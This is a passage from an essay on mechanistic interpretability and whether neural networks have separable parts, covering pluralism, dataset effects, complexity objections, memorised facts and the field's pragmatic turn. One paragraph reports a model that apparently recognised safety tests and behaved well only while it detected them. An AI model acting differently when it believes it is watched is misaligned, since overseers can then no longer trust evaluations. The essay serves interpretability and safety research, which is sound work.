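Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition. They object to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which Sharkey and colleagues use, because it presupposes that there is one natural way to divide a network, regardless of what researchers want to explain. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without regarding any of these as the only real level of mechanism. For example, the firing of a neuron is a single step to someone studying a brain circuit, but a whole mechanism with ion channels as its parts to someone studying the neuron.

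Explanatory pluralism holds that the best decomposition depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

By that standard, a decomposition can still be wrong. Labeling the neuron that counts ones as either OR or AND leads to false predictions, and so does the previous section's split of a weight into 2 + 2 − 2. Those predictions are false whatever the purpose of the decomposition. Pluralism carries a risk when someone has only one purpose in mind, because a false description can be good enough for a narrow use, such as steering a model on familiar prompts.

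A biologist can accept both an organ and its cells as parts because they are at different levels. The XOR networks are a harder case for pluralists because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of them at the same level and with the same purpose. A pluralist can treat the explanations that pass every test as equally good until a new test separates them. This is reasonable for predicting outputs but unsatisfying for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

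Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well a proposed explanation fits a network is a matter of fact. Their view allows many decompositions, since a network could contain explanations at several levels, but it rules out accepting an explanation only because it is useful.

### Parts that depend on the data

Researchers also choose which text to use when they look for parts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to recent findings by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one main job. The essay argues that a good theory should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, so the findings are only as general as the prompts used to reach them. It recommends testing neurons on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, prompts designed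 to defeat a model's safety training, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

testingthewaters reports no experiments, but older evidence supports the concern. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers found that one neuron in the language model BERT responded most strongly to sentences with a clear common pattern. In a different dataset the pattern vanished, and the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Tigges and colleagues went some way towards meeting this problem when their AI agents wrote new text to activate each neuron, though agents that start from a description may not think of inputs that contradict it.

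The data can affect the boundaries between parts as well as their descriptions. A method that rewards sparse use can tell two jobs apart only if the data sometimes contain one without the other. If every text about chess in a dataset were also in Russian, the method might find a single part for "Russian chess", even in a model that handles the two separately. The model's weights are the same whichever dataset the researchers choose, so this limits their evidence but is not a reason to think the model has no parts of its own.

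### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that useful parts of the right kind exist at all. Their argument has five premises.

1. Modern AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Complex systems have properties that their components lack, so scientists study them at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, do not track single molecules.
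3. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture them. If a paragraph could, engineers would not have needed such a large model.
4. A short explanation leaves out edge cases, which is often where the risks are.
5. More than a decade of research has produced almost no lasting results.

They conclude that the field should receive fewer resources and that researchers should work from the top down.

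The first premise is true of large networks, but a system can still be divided if the connections between its parts are weak. In Simon's building, the rooms count as separate parts because heat flows only weakly between them. Division becomes difficult when thousands of weak effects add up to a strong one. Researchers can check for this by ablating groups of components.

As for the second premise, living things are complex systems too, and biologists have found many mechanisms in them. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend borrowing the life sciences' discovery strategies to understand how a trained system works as a whole. Williams and colleagues likewise reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones.

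Representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, also needs parts of some kind. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest. This is useful only if strengthening honesty leaves most of the model's other abilities alone, which is a form of separability. Their second premise therefore counts more against explaining a model neuron by neuron than against parts in general.

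The third premise sets a very demanding standard for an explanation, since a long description, like the telephone directory mentioned earlier, can still be useful if a person can read it one entry at a time. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao, raises a similar worry, that AI models inherit more of the world's detail than any person could contain. The commenter then considers a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the model given enough time. That goal still requires parts that a person can study one at a time, even if it doesn't require a short explanation.

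The point about edge cases is more troubling, and some interpretability researchers agree with it. Google DeepMind's team believes that networks have "some legible structure" and also a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". If a rare failure depends on that tail, we can't predict it from a good account of the main structure. But some failures follow from the main structure, like the missing brackets that Gao and colleagues predicted from their bracket-counting circuit.

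Hendrycks and Hiscott support the last premise with several disappointing results. In one case, researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components involved in one task, but these components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Such cases justify caution about new claims, but the artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* show that a method can miss parts that are there. Three months after the AI Frontiers article, Potts (2025) also gave a more positive view of the record, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

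### Memorised facts

If some of a network's computation has no useful parts, the recall of memorised facts is a likely example. Suppose a model has to remember which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, and the names give no clue. There are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible tables of answers, so specifying one takes about 1,500 × log₂ 3, or 2,377, bits. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than that, so an explanation of almost any table cannot be much shorter than the table.

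In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a real case similar to this one in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. The language model Pythia 2.8B can recall which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. Using ablations, the team isolated five MLP layers, containing about 50,000 neurons, that look up the sport from the athlete's name, but they could not explain how the layers do this. When an experiment ruled out one hypothesis, similar ones always remained, and these were often harder to test.

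The team then argued that nobody should have expected a neat explanation. A network that generalises can use properties that many inputs share, such as a vertical edge in a picture, and its intermediate values may represent those properties. Shared properties don't help with pure memorisation. Each neuron assigns an arbitrary number to each input, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network adds up the neurons' numbers for an input to get its answer. The only complete interpretation would be to write out the whole table.

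A network could work well without describable parts. Suppose 1,000 neurons vote on a yes-or-no fact about each person, and each neuron is right about a random 55 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Every neuron contributes to every answer, removing one makes almost no difference, and the only way to describe what a neuron does is to list its votes. The team considered a hypothesis of this kind for the sports facts but had no efficient way to search its many possible versions.

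Still, a table that nobody can shorten may have separable entries, for instance if the network devotes one neuron to each athlete. The team's argument shows that a network doesn't have to store facts in separable entries, but it doesn't rule out that some networks do.

The five layers together also count as a part, because they have an easily stated function, turning a name into a sport, and the team could separate them from the rest of the model. The team recommended leaving the layers' internals unanalyzed and studying how later layers use their output. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) did find structure in factual recall. When a model completes a sentence about which country the Colosseum is in, several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer, and their contributions add up. Anthropic's 2026 neuron study, described earlier, also found that many of the neurons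 behind a fact represent related concepts.

Much of what a language model learns mixes rules with exceptions. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorise "children". Google DeepMind's team thought it reasonable to look for meaningful intermediate values when a model applies the rule, but not when it recalls an exception. If that is right, researchers can divide a network into smaller parts until they reach a lookup table, and dividing the table further explains nothing.

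### The pragmatic turn

Two years later, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the same team had given up on complete reverse engineering. Features seem to be in superposition across several layers, other components compensate when researchers ablate one, and sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors. Inherently interpretable models are also too expensive to train at the scale of the leading models, which now use long chains of reasoning and external tools that make their behaviour harder to trace.

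The team was also disappointed by how little its methods helped with practical tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that detectors built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The team contrasts this with a case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed this detection with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which required very little understanding of the model.

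The resources the search requires and the success of simpler methods are reasons to doubt that looking for parts is worthwhile, but they are not reasons to doubt that the parts exist. The persistent errors and the way parts compensate for one another do bear on whether a network has separable parts, but better methods might reduce the errors, and parts that compensate for one another can still be separable. The team says it cannot rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment. Nanda sounds more pessimistic in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where the interviewer, Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers.

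Several researchers objected to the change of direction. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao replied that the field was finding ever simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that if researchers judge interpretability by its performance on practical tasks, the surviving methods will be those that beat simple alternatives, whether or not they produce any understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) seeks a position between the two camps and argues that each misses something important.

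The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks, offers a way to make progress on the dispute. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding these networks, and researchers probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions. Searching networks this small takes little compute, and their tasks follow rules instead of requiring a store of arbitrary facts. If researchers still cannot find useful parts in them after a serious effort, it will be hard to blame a lack of compute or the presence of memorised facts.
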